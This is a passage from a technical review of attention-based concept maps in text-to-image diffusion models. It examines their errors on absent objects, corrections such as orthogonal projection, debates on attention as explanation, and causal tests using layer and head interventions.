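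Zhang and Zhang also point out that a single starting patch can miss repeated objects. If a picture has two apples with no links between them, the map covers only one. They suggest starting from several patches, but a rule that accepts a second peak for the second apple might also accept one on a tomato, so some of the leakage could return.

### Outlining what isn't there

Every image has a patch with the highest weight, even if the concept is not in the image. AnchorDiff will therefore produce an outline for any word. This problem doesn't show up in Zhang and Zhang's test because they asked only about objects that were present. Other methods that use a cut-off at the mean have the same problem, because some patches are always above the mean unless the map is completely flat.

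Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, measured how often such maps mark the wrong thing. They gave DAAM photographs from ImageNet-Segmentation with either the correct name of the object or the name of something absent, and compared both maps with the outline of the actual object. They used Stable Diffusion 2 and ran it once on each photograph with a little added noise.

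DAAM's maps had an mIoU of 65.71 percent with the correct name and 59.49 percent with the wrong one, so they outlined the dog almost as well with the wrong name. Mean average precision fell by only about 2 points, from 88.55 to 86.39 percent. LeGrad, a gradient-based method used with the image-text model CLIP, had an mIoU of 58.66 percent with the correct name and 40.88 percent with the wrong one. It outlined the object less accurately than DAAM but was much more sensitive to the word.

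This is direct evidence of the benchmark weakness that DINO's high scores had already suggested. The error matters most when a model leaves out something the prompt asked for, because a map for "giraffe" that neatly outlines a zebra could convince the user that the model had drawn a giraffe.

### Why similar words share a map

Bilgiç and colleagues trace the error to the similarity of the words' vectors. Let a_A be the vector for an object in the picture and a_B the vector for an absent one, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. One can split a_B into a part along a_A and a remainder r at right angles to it:

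a_B = cos θ · a_A + r

Now suppose the map is a linear function of the word's vector, so that the map of a sum is the sum of the maps. If V_A, V_B and V_r are the maps for a_A, a_B and r, then

V_B = cos θ · V_A + V_r

The map for the absent object thus contains a fainter copy of the map for the present one. For example, suppose "dog" has the vector (1, 0) and "sheep" has (0.8, 0.6), and a photograph has a dog patch, (2, 0), and a grass patch, (0, 0.5). If we score patches by dot products, the map for "dog" is 2 on the dog patch and 0 on the grass patch, and the map for "sheep" is 1.6 and 0.3. The 1.6 is 0.8 times the "dog" score, and the 0.3 comes from the remainder of the "sheep" vector, (0, 0.6).

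Some of this leakage should be almost universal. Bilgiç and colleagues compared the text vectors of all 1,000 ImageNet class names and found a minimum cosine similarity of 0.097 between any two and an average of 0.59. But the equation doesn't establish that the copy of V_A dominates the map, because V_r can add to, hide or cancel that copy.

The similarity of two names correlates only weakly with the strength of the false map. For DAAM, the correlation was 0.29, so similarity accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. For the other methods Bilgiç and colleagues tested, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.35. These correlations are too low for a useful prediction about any one picture, although Bilgiç and colleagues say the text vectors alone are enough to predict the severity of the error. The prominence of the object probably matters too, since a dog in the centre of a photograph may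 attract attention from almost any noun.

The assumption of linearity is also doubtful for DAAM, because it reads attention weights after a softmax. Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a linear approximation is good enough because their correction changes the word's vector only slightly. However, removing a single distractor with the average similarity of 0.59 rotates the vector by 36 degrees, which is not a slight change. In DAAM, they can limit this rotation with a weight that sets how much of the shared part they subtract.

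### Subtracting what the words share

Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection, removes the shared part before computing the map. The user needs a dictionary of distractors, words that the map should not respond to. The program then refines the vector of the target as follows:

1. Find the distractor most similar to the current vector.
2. Add it to the set of chosen distractors, and subtract from the original vector everything that a combination of the chosen distractors can reproduce.
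3. Repeat for a set number of distractors, and rescale the result to length 1.

DAAM applies this to the key vectors in each head and layer, before the softmax. Bilgiç and colleagues tried four dictionaries, including the other class names in the dataset and 40-word lists that Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote for each class. Each Gemini list contains 15 things that look like the target, 15 that often appear beside it, and 10 broader or narrower terms. The researchers left out words too close to the target. Synonyms that this filter missed in one dictionary lowered mIoU by 1.33 points on average, because subtracting "hound" from "dog" leaves very little.

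In the example, subtracting "dog" from "sheep" leaves (0, 0.6), or (0, 1) after rescaling. The dog patch now scores 0 instead of 1.6, so the projection removes the false match. But the grass scores 0.5 and becomes the brightest patch, so a cut-off at the mean would mark it as sheep instead of leaving the map empty.

It also weakens correct matches. A patch of real sheep with the vector (1.6, 1.2) would score 2 before the projection and 1.2 after it, because much of what identifies a sheep, such as being a furry animal, is also true of a dog.

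For DAAM with the Gemini dictionary, the projection raised mIoU for the correct name by 0.63 points and lowered it for the wrong name by 0.46, to 59.03 percent. The gap widened from 6.2 to 7.3 points, but the wrong name's map still outlines the object almost as well as the correct name's. Mean average precision for the wrong name, however, rose by 0.94.

Bilgiç and colleagues put more emphasis on AUROC, which is calculated from both maps of a photograph together. It is the probability that a random object pixel in the map for the correct name scores higher than a random pixel that should score low, which can be a background pixel in the same map or any pixel in the map for the wrong name. The projection raised DAAM's AUROC from 83.07 to 85.48 percent, and to 88.12 percent with a dictionary from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

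The results for other methods and data are mixed. With the Gemini dictionary, mIoU rose by an average of 3.4 points for correct names and 0.15 for wrong ones across nine combinations of method and model, so the gap widened because the correct maps improved. On COCO, with the class names as the dictionary, DAAM's mIoU rose by 8.81 points for correct names and 1.78 for wrong ones, but its AUROC fell by 0.91. This result doesn't support Bilgiç and colleagues' statement that the projection consistently improves the separation between present and absent concepts. They chose the settings by searching for a wider gap on 20 samples, and searching for lower scores for wrong names might have given a different balance between the two.

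Bilgiç and colleagues got clearer results in a study with 200 participants. They showed people maps of photographs with at least two objects and asked which object the model was focusing on, with "none of them" as an option. People answered correctly more often, and with more confidence, when the maps used the projection. The dictionary contained only two objects in the photograph and one that was absent, so the projection could subtract exactly the objects that a map would otherwise have marked by mistake. A user can copy this approach by naming the things visible in the picture, which is easier than compiling 40 distractors.

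### Absent concepts in ConceptAttention

Bilgiç and colleagues did not test ConceptAttention, and their results for DAAM may not carry over. The derivation does hold for ConceptAttention's dot products within a layer, with output vectors in place of text vectors, because the dot products are linear in the concept's output vector. But the softmax over concepts then makes the final score nonlinear.

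The output vectors may add another source of error. A concept token's attention weights must add up to 1 even when the concept is absent from the image. In the earlier picture of a cat's face, its flank and the sky, suppose "sheep" has weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on the three patches. Its output vector is (1.6, 0.4), made up mostly of cat values, and its dot products are 3.2 with each part of the cat and 0.8 with the sky. The map for "sheep" therefore outlines the cat, even if the initial text vectors for the two words had nothing in common. Subtracting "cat" from the initial text vector for "sheep" would not prevent this, so the projection would have to come after the attention operation in each layer. The token can also attend to itself and to other concepts, which might reduce the problem.

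ConceptAttention's concept list offers a simpler defence against marking absent objects. If the list contains "cat" and "sky" as well as "sheep", and each patch is labelled with its highest-scoring concept, "sheep" may be assigned no patches. Unlike a cut-off at the mean, this rule can show that an object is absent. It works only if every region of the picture has a better match on the list, so a lake could still be labelled "sheep" if the list doesn't include "lake".

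A user can check a suspicious map by querying a few things that are not in the picture. If "piano" gives nearly the same map as "sheep", the map shows where the main object is and is no evidence of a sheep. The same comparison would make a useful benchmark. It would run ConceptAttention on each ImageNet-Segmentation photograph with one correct and one wrong name, first with only background concepts on the list and then with the real object listed too. If the wrong name's score fell sharply in the second run, that would show that competition between concepts is enough to suppress absent objects, without any projection.

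## What a map shows about the model that made the image

If a map of "dog" outlines the dog perfectly, the model's vectors contain enough information to locate the dog. The map is also some evidence, but not proof, that the model itself represents those patches as a dog. It doesn't test whether that representation caused the model to draw a dog there, because concept tokens take information from the image without influencing it.

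### Locating, representing and causing

Segmentation scores can't show what caused an object to appear in a generated image, because most of the tests use photographs. When Helbling and colleagues map a dog in a photograph, the map can be excellent even though Flux had no part in producing the dog. An equally good map of a generated dog therefore doesn't prove that the vectors behind the map produced it. Halfway through generation, the image already contains a rough dog, and the concept token's map may only reflect what earlier steps drew.

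It is harder to tell whether the model represents a dog there. ConceptAttention provides some evidence that it does, because the method trains nothing and passes concept tokens only through weights that the generator already applies to prompts. A classifier trained on outlined dogs could learn to find them from details that the generator ignores. But the generator never makes the method's final comparison between output vectors, and a map can follow something that merely accompanies the concept. If the vectors record fur, for example, the map for "dog" will be bright on most dogs. Testing a picture of a hairless dog beside a fur coat would help show whether the map follows the dog or the fur. A map for an absent object can also outline the main object in the image, which is another reason for caution.

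### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had a similar argument about whether a language model's attention weights, which add up to 1, can be read as each input's share of responsibility for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a variety of language tasks and concluded that the weights can't be read this way. The weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a small change in each input would change the output. Very different weights could also lead to equivalent predictions.

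In the earlier example, the fur patch put weights of 0.944 on "cat" and 0.056 on "sky". If the two words had the same value vector, the patch would receive that vector whether it used these weights or an even split, so the weights would not show which word mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one, and that a test has to take the whole model into account. They proposed comparing the learned weights with uniform ones, measuring how much the weights vary between random seeds, using frozen weights in a separate diagnostic, and training a whole model to have misleading attention. Even when they found alternative weights that preserved the predictions, those weights did badly on the diagnostic. They concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

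*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why a developer who wants to know which input words mattered would use attention, when input saliency methods are designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the debate over attention unlikely to end soon.

The objections hardly matter to someone who uses an image map only to outline an object, because an outline requires only the object's location. They apply in full when someone presents the map as the reason the model drew the object. ConceptAttention avoids the problem of identical values by comparing output vectors, but that still doesn't show why the model drew the object. Input saliency takes a lot of computation here, which is partly why Tang and colleagues turned to attention.

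### Taking a word out of the prompt

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, measure a word's influence without gradients or attention. They compare the model's noise predictions with and without the word:

i_j = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(z | c) − ε̂(z | c, y))_j²] dα

Here y is the word, c is the rest of the prompt, z is the noisy image and j is one position in it. E is the average over random noise, and the integral is over noise levels α. If the model predicts 0.5 at some position with the word and 0.2 without it, the squared difference is 0.09. If it predicts 0.5 both times, the difference is zero and the word adds nothing there.

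The test of the measure used COCO photographs. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was run backwards to turn each photograph into noise, then forwards with a word missing from the caption. In one photograph of a woman in a hospital, the attention map for "bed" highlighted the bed, but leaving out the word had no effect because the rest of the caption already implied a bed. The information measure for "bed" was correctly low. Across the photographs, the information measure was much better than attention at predicting how much the whole image would change. Both methods predicted the location of local changes well but did poorly when a small change in the prompt altered the whole picture.

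Yet the information measure was slightly worse at outlining objects. With 50 steps, its mIoU was 32.3 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for DAAM's attention maps and 42.5 percent for the two combined. A better segmentation score therefore does not guarantee that a map reflects a word's effect.

The hospital example also shows the limit of removing words. The bed stayed in the picture, so something in the network still produced it, and finding out what requires intervening inside the model.

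### Replacing the text in chosen layers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the layers through which a word affects the picture. For each layer, they computed how much a prompt token j contributes to a patch i:

contribution = ‖ Σ_h a_ij v_j W_o ‖

The sum runs over the attention heads h. In each head, a_ij is the patch's weight on the token, v_j is the token's value vector and W_o is the output projection. The bars mean the length of the resulting vector. Unlike a raw attention weight, this measure accounts for the length of the value vector. Averaging the result over patches, prompts and random seeds gives each layer one score.

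The score is only a correlation, so the researchers tested it by changing the text. They ran Flux with a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" and again with "a character walking through a desert". They then replaced the prompt tokens in the highest-scoring layers of the Batman run with those from the other run. If Batman disappeared from the image, those layers had been supplying the information about him.

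The dataset covers 1,108 artistic styles and 171 other targets, including celebrities, landmarks, copyrighted characters and animals. In PixArt-α, a 28-layer generator, replacing the text in four layers was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80 percent of the artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight layers and Van Gogh's about twelve. In Flux, the intervention removed characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals. Knowledge of animals therefore seems to be spread over more layers, so a few layers could contribute to drawing a cat even if changing them had little effect.

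Zarei and colleagues also compared their choice of layers with an exhaustive search. In PixArt-α, replacing the text in the six layers with the highest contribution scores lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.778. The best of all 28 windows of six consecutive layers lowered it to 0.767. Choosing layers by score achieved 86 percent of the best window's drop with about a 28th of the computation. The comparison doesn't include the result for a typical window, which would show how much better the score is than choosing at random.

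These results are good evidence that the text entering certain layers shapes the picture. In Flux, though, the intervention changes more than the word, because the replacement tokens come from a run that drew a different character and already contain information from that picture. The scores are also averages over all patches, so they identify layers but not positions.

*TexTailor* (2026) separates a layer's use of text from its other functions. Removing whole layers from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux did the most damage at the beginning and end of the network. Disabling only the text in Flux did more damage in the dual-stream layers than in the others. ConceptAttention uses those same dual-stream layers, so its maps at least come from layers where the prompt has a strong effect.

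### Skipping a layer

*Concept Guidance* skips layers to find out which ones affect hands, visible text and general attractiveness. A skipped layer passes its input on unchanged. For each layer i, the method computes

I_i = D_i(prompt with the concept) − D_i(prompt without it)

where D_i is the average squared difference between the noise predictions with a prompt and with no prompt, both made with layer i skipped. The second prompt differs from the first only in leaving out the concept.

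The researchers also measured how useful each layer is in practice. They generated images while steering away from the prediction made without that layer, which exaggerates whatever the layer contributes. If the full network predicts 1.0 and the network without the layer predicts 0.8, doubling the difference of 0.2 gives 1.2. Automatic tools scored the hands, text or attractiveness of the results. Across layers, these scores correlated with I_i at 0.692 to 0.956.

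*Concept Guidance* takes this strong correlation as confirmation that layers with a high I_i are responsible for the concept. But D_i describes the network without layer i. If that layer were responsible for hands, skipping it should make the prediction depend less on whether the prompt mentions hands, which would lower I_i. The formula as written therefore doesn't explain why the correlation should be positive.

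Steering with the best few layers raised image scores by 8.1 percent on average compared with standard guidance. Much of that gain came from PixArt-α, whose score for hands rose from 0.357 to 0.509. The average gains were 3.3 percent in Flux, 3.5 percent in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.9 percent in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In Flux, the score for visible text rose from 0.481 to 0.510, but the score for hands barely changed, from 0.672 to 0.675.

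In *Concept Guidance*, choosing which layers to skip for each concept outperformed skipping one fixed layer by 5.6 percent on average and by up to 24.5 percent. This is the paper's best evidence that layers specialise, because both versions skip layers and only the choice differs. But skipping a layer removes everything it does, so a layer that improves hands may improve fine detail in general.

### When attention points to the wrong heads

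The clearest mismatch between attention and effect comes from Qwen-Image, a generator that, like FLUX.2, wraps the prompt in a chat template. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* describes an experiment with two runs, prompted with "An apple" and "A banana". The researchers copied the queries, keys and values of one attention head after another from the banana run into the apple run.

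When the researchers first copied the heads that attend most to the prompt words, the picture drifted towards a human portrait, which is what the model draws when it has no prompt. If those heads determined what the model draws, copying them first should have quickly produced a banana. When the researchers started with the heads that attend least to the prompt words, the apple became a banana after they had copied about 18 percent of the 1,440 heads.

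Further interventions suggest that the patches take in the prompt's meaning in the first layer, that the template tokens pick it up from the patches in the second, and that later layers read it from the template tokens. Blocking the template tokens' attention to the prompt words left the apple almost unchanged, while blocking their attention to the patches destroyed it within two layers. These experiments used a single denoising step of a model adapted for very fast generation, so the information may take a different route when there are more steps.

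The paper calls the heads that attend most to the prompt "causally inert", which is too strong because replacing them destroyed the apple. A pruning test supports a narrower conclusion. The researchers removed 288 heads during the last 80 percent of the steps and checked whether the pictures still contained what the prompt described.

| Heads removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Those that attend most to the prompt words | 75.5 |
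| Those that attend most to the template | 69.6 |
| Random | 51.3 |

Once the early steps have determined what the object is, the picture depends unusually little on the heads that attend most to the prompt. A map of "apple" from those heads could be sharp and still show attention that barely affects the picture. This result doesn't hold for every model. When *Seg4Diff* blurred the attention to words in layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 3, the pictures no longer matched their prompts.

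Blocking one token can also leave other routes for information open. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* found that padding tokens in an image editor absorb information from the reference picture. An intervention may also affect more than its target. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) discouraged attention to "sinks", tokens that attract a large share of attention. Average scores fell by 0.19 percent in FLUX.1 and 2.79 percent in Infinity-2B. Because many sinks are also corner patches or lie on the boundary between text and image, the paper treats these changes as a sign of how sensitive those pathways are and doesn't attribute them to the sinks alone.

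None of these experiments tests whether the patches a map highlights are where the prompt takes effect. One could generate a cat, save the map halfway through, and repeat the run, replacing the attention outputs in only the highlighted patches with outputs computed from a prompt containing "dog". A control run would make the same replacement in an equal number of other patches. If only the first replacement turned the cat into a dog, the map would have correctly marked where the prompt takes effect. The test should cover several layers at once because Flux seems to spread its knowledge of animals widely across layers.

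### Finding heads and features instead

With other tools, users can look for the parts of a model that handle a concept, then change those parts and see how the image changes. These tools require more preparation than a concept token does.

| Tool | What it finds | Preparation | Test of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | Where a named concept is in one image | None | None |
| Head relevance vectors | Attention heads linked to a named concept | 2,100 generated images | Weakening the heads |
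| Sparse autoencoder | Recurring patterns in a layer's vectors | 80,000 image-prompt pairs | Editing the patterns |

A head relevance vector lists how strongly each attention head responds to a concept. Park, Ko and colleagues built these vectors for 34 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024), using the ranking they later applied to DAAM's maps. The profiling took 105,000 generation steps (2,100 images at 50 steps each), but is needed only once per model.

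They tested the vectors by weakening heads in order of relevance. In a picture of a copper object, the copper look disappeared after they weakened the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started from the least relevant heads, it remained until they had weakened 71. The order clearly matters, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret because "weakening" a head meant multiplying its attention map by −2, which reverses and doubles its contribution instead of removing it.

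The vectors can also correct mistakes. Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, such as a fruit when "Apple" means the electronics company. Park and colleagues cut the rate of such errors from 63.0 to 15.9 percent by strengthening the heads for the intended meaning and weakening those for the other.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each of a layer's vectors as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a single recognisable meaning. It doesn't start from a list of concepts. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) trained one for each layer of PixArt-α and let it adjust to the noise level. They report 40 hours of training on eight A100s.

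The features they describe include "near", "far" and "shadow", and parts of objects, such as an eagle's beak. The researchers still had to guide the naming by collecting 1,000 images of each target and looking for matching activity. The dictionary is sparse, but 5 percent of its 73,728 features are still active for each vector. That is about 3,700 features, far more than anyone could read through.

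The autoencoder's reconstruction also loses some information. When Huang and colleagues put the reconstructed vectors back into the model, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures rose only from 7.30 to 7.45 with their default settings, but it rose to 10.49 in an early layer. Editing the features directly tests whether they affect the image. Compared with Stable Diffusion 1.4, editing cut the share of unsafe prompts that produced unsafe pictures from 17.80 to 0.64 percent, although the distance measure worsened from 16.40 to 19.72.

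A concept token is the better choice for locating a known object in one picture because it needs no profiling or training. Much stronger evidence supports the other tools for changing how a model treats a concept or finding which heads it depends on.

### Uses for inspection

Concept maps have been tested most thoroughly as an extra input to a trained network. MMDiff, by Akarken and colleagues, keeps Flux frozen and trains small decoders, with about 36 million weights, to produce outlines and depth maps. The decoders receive Flux's internal vectors along with the concept maps, so the method requires full access to Flux's weights. The table shows how the results on real photographs changed with the input. Depth error is the average error as a share of the true depth.

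| Input to the decoder | Segmentation mIoU (%) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stream vectors, one noise level | 50.20 | 0.478 |
| With averaged cross-attention maps | 58.31 | 0.455 |
| With concept maps | 63.77 | 0.431 |
| With concept maps, four noise levels | 78.90 | 0.118 |

Concept maps add 13.6 points of mIoU at one noise level, 5.5 more than cross-attention maps do. That comparison somewhat favours concept maps, because the cross-attention maps average over every word in the prompt. Akarken and colleagues attribute a gain of 28.7 points to using several noise levels, but that figure includes the 13.6 points from the concept maps. The noise levels themselves add 15.1. We can't tell how much the concept maps still contribute to the best result without a version that has four noise levels and no concept maps.

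On 200 images generated by Flux, the decoders' outlines had an mIoU of 72.25 percent against labels that people had checked. The best earlier method scored 62.56 percent, but it was tested on images from its own, older generator, and those images may have been easier or harder to label.

**Making editing masks.** To repaint only the dog, an editing tool needs a mask of the dog's pixels, and it doesn't matter why the model drew them. Helbling and colleagues note that editing tools already use cross-attention maps for this, but they didn't test their own maps in an editor. Their segmentation scores suggest the maps would work for large objects, with a cut-off the user can adjust. Making the mask requires the weights of a model that can carry concept tokens, though not necessarily the model that made the picture. Any editor can use the finished mask.

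Concept maps are better at showing where an object is than whether it is there. To check whether a picture contained something, Zarei and colleagues used the vision-language model LLaVA, and *TexTailor* used another, Qwen2.5-VL. Such models need only the finished picture, not access to the generator. A sensible procedure is to use one to check that the requested object is present, and then use the concept map to locate it. Nobody has yet measured how often ConceptAttention alone would correctly determine whether an object is present.

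An inspector can use concept tokens to look for things the prompt never mentioned, but has to guess what to look for. Helbling and colleagues don't report how often the method would detect unwanted content or raise a false alarm. It might be faster than checking the finished picture, because a program with access to the weights could stop the run as soon as something suspicious appeared. This use would require a test on maps from early, noisy steps.

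**Studying bias.** Helbling and colleagues write in their impact statement that their work "could be used to understand the biases present in models", but they report no such study. One can learn whether a generator draws most nurses as women by counting finished pictures, without access to the model's weights. With the weights, one could also query "woman" and "man" at each step to see how early the difference appears. The list of queried concepts would also need background ones, such as "wall". To find out whether the word "nurse" causes the difference, one would have to replace it with "person" in chosen layers, as Zarei and colleagues did with Batman, and count again.
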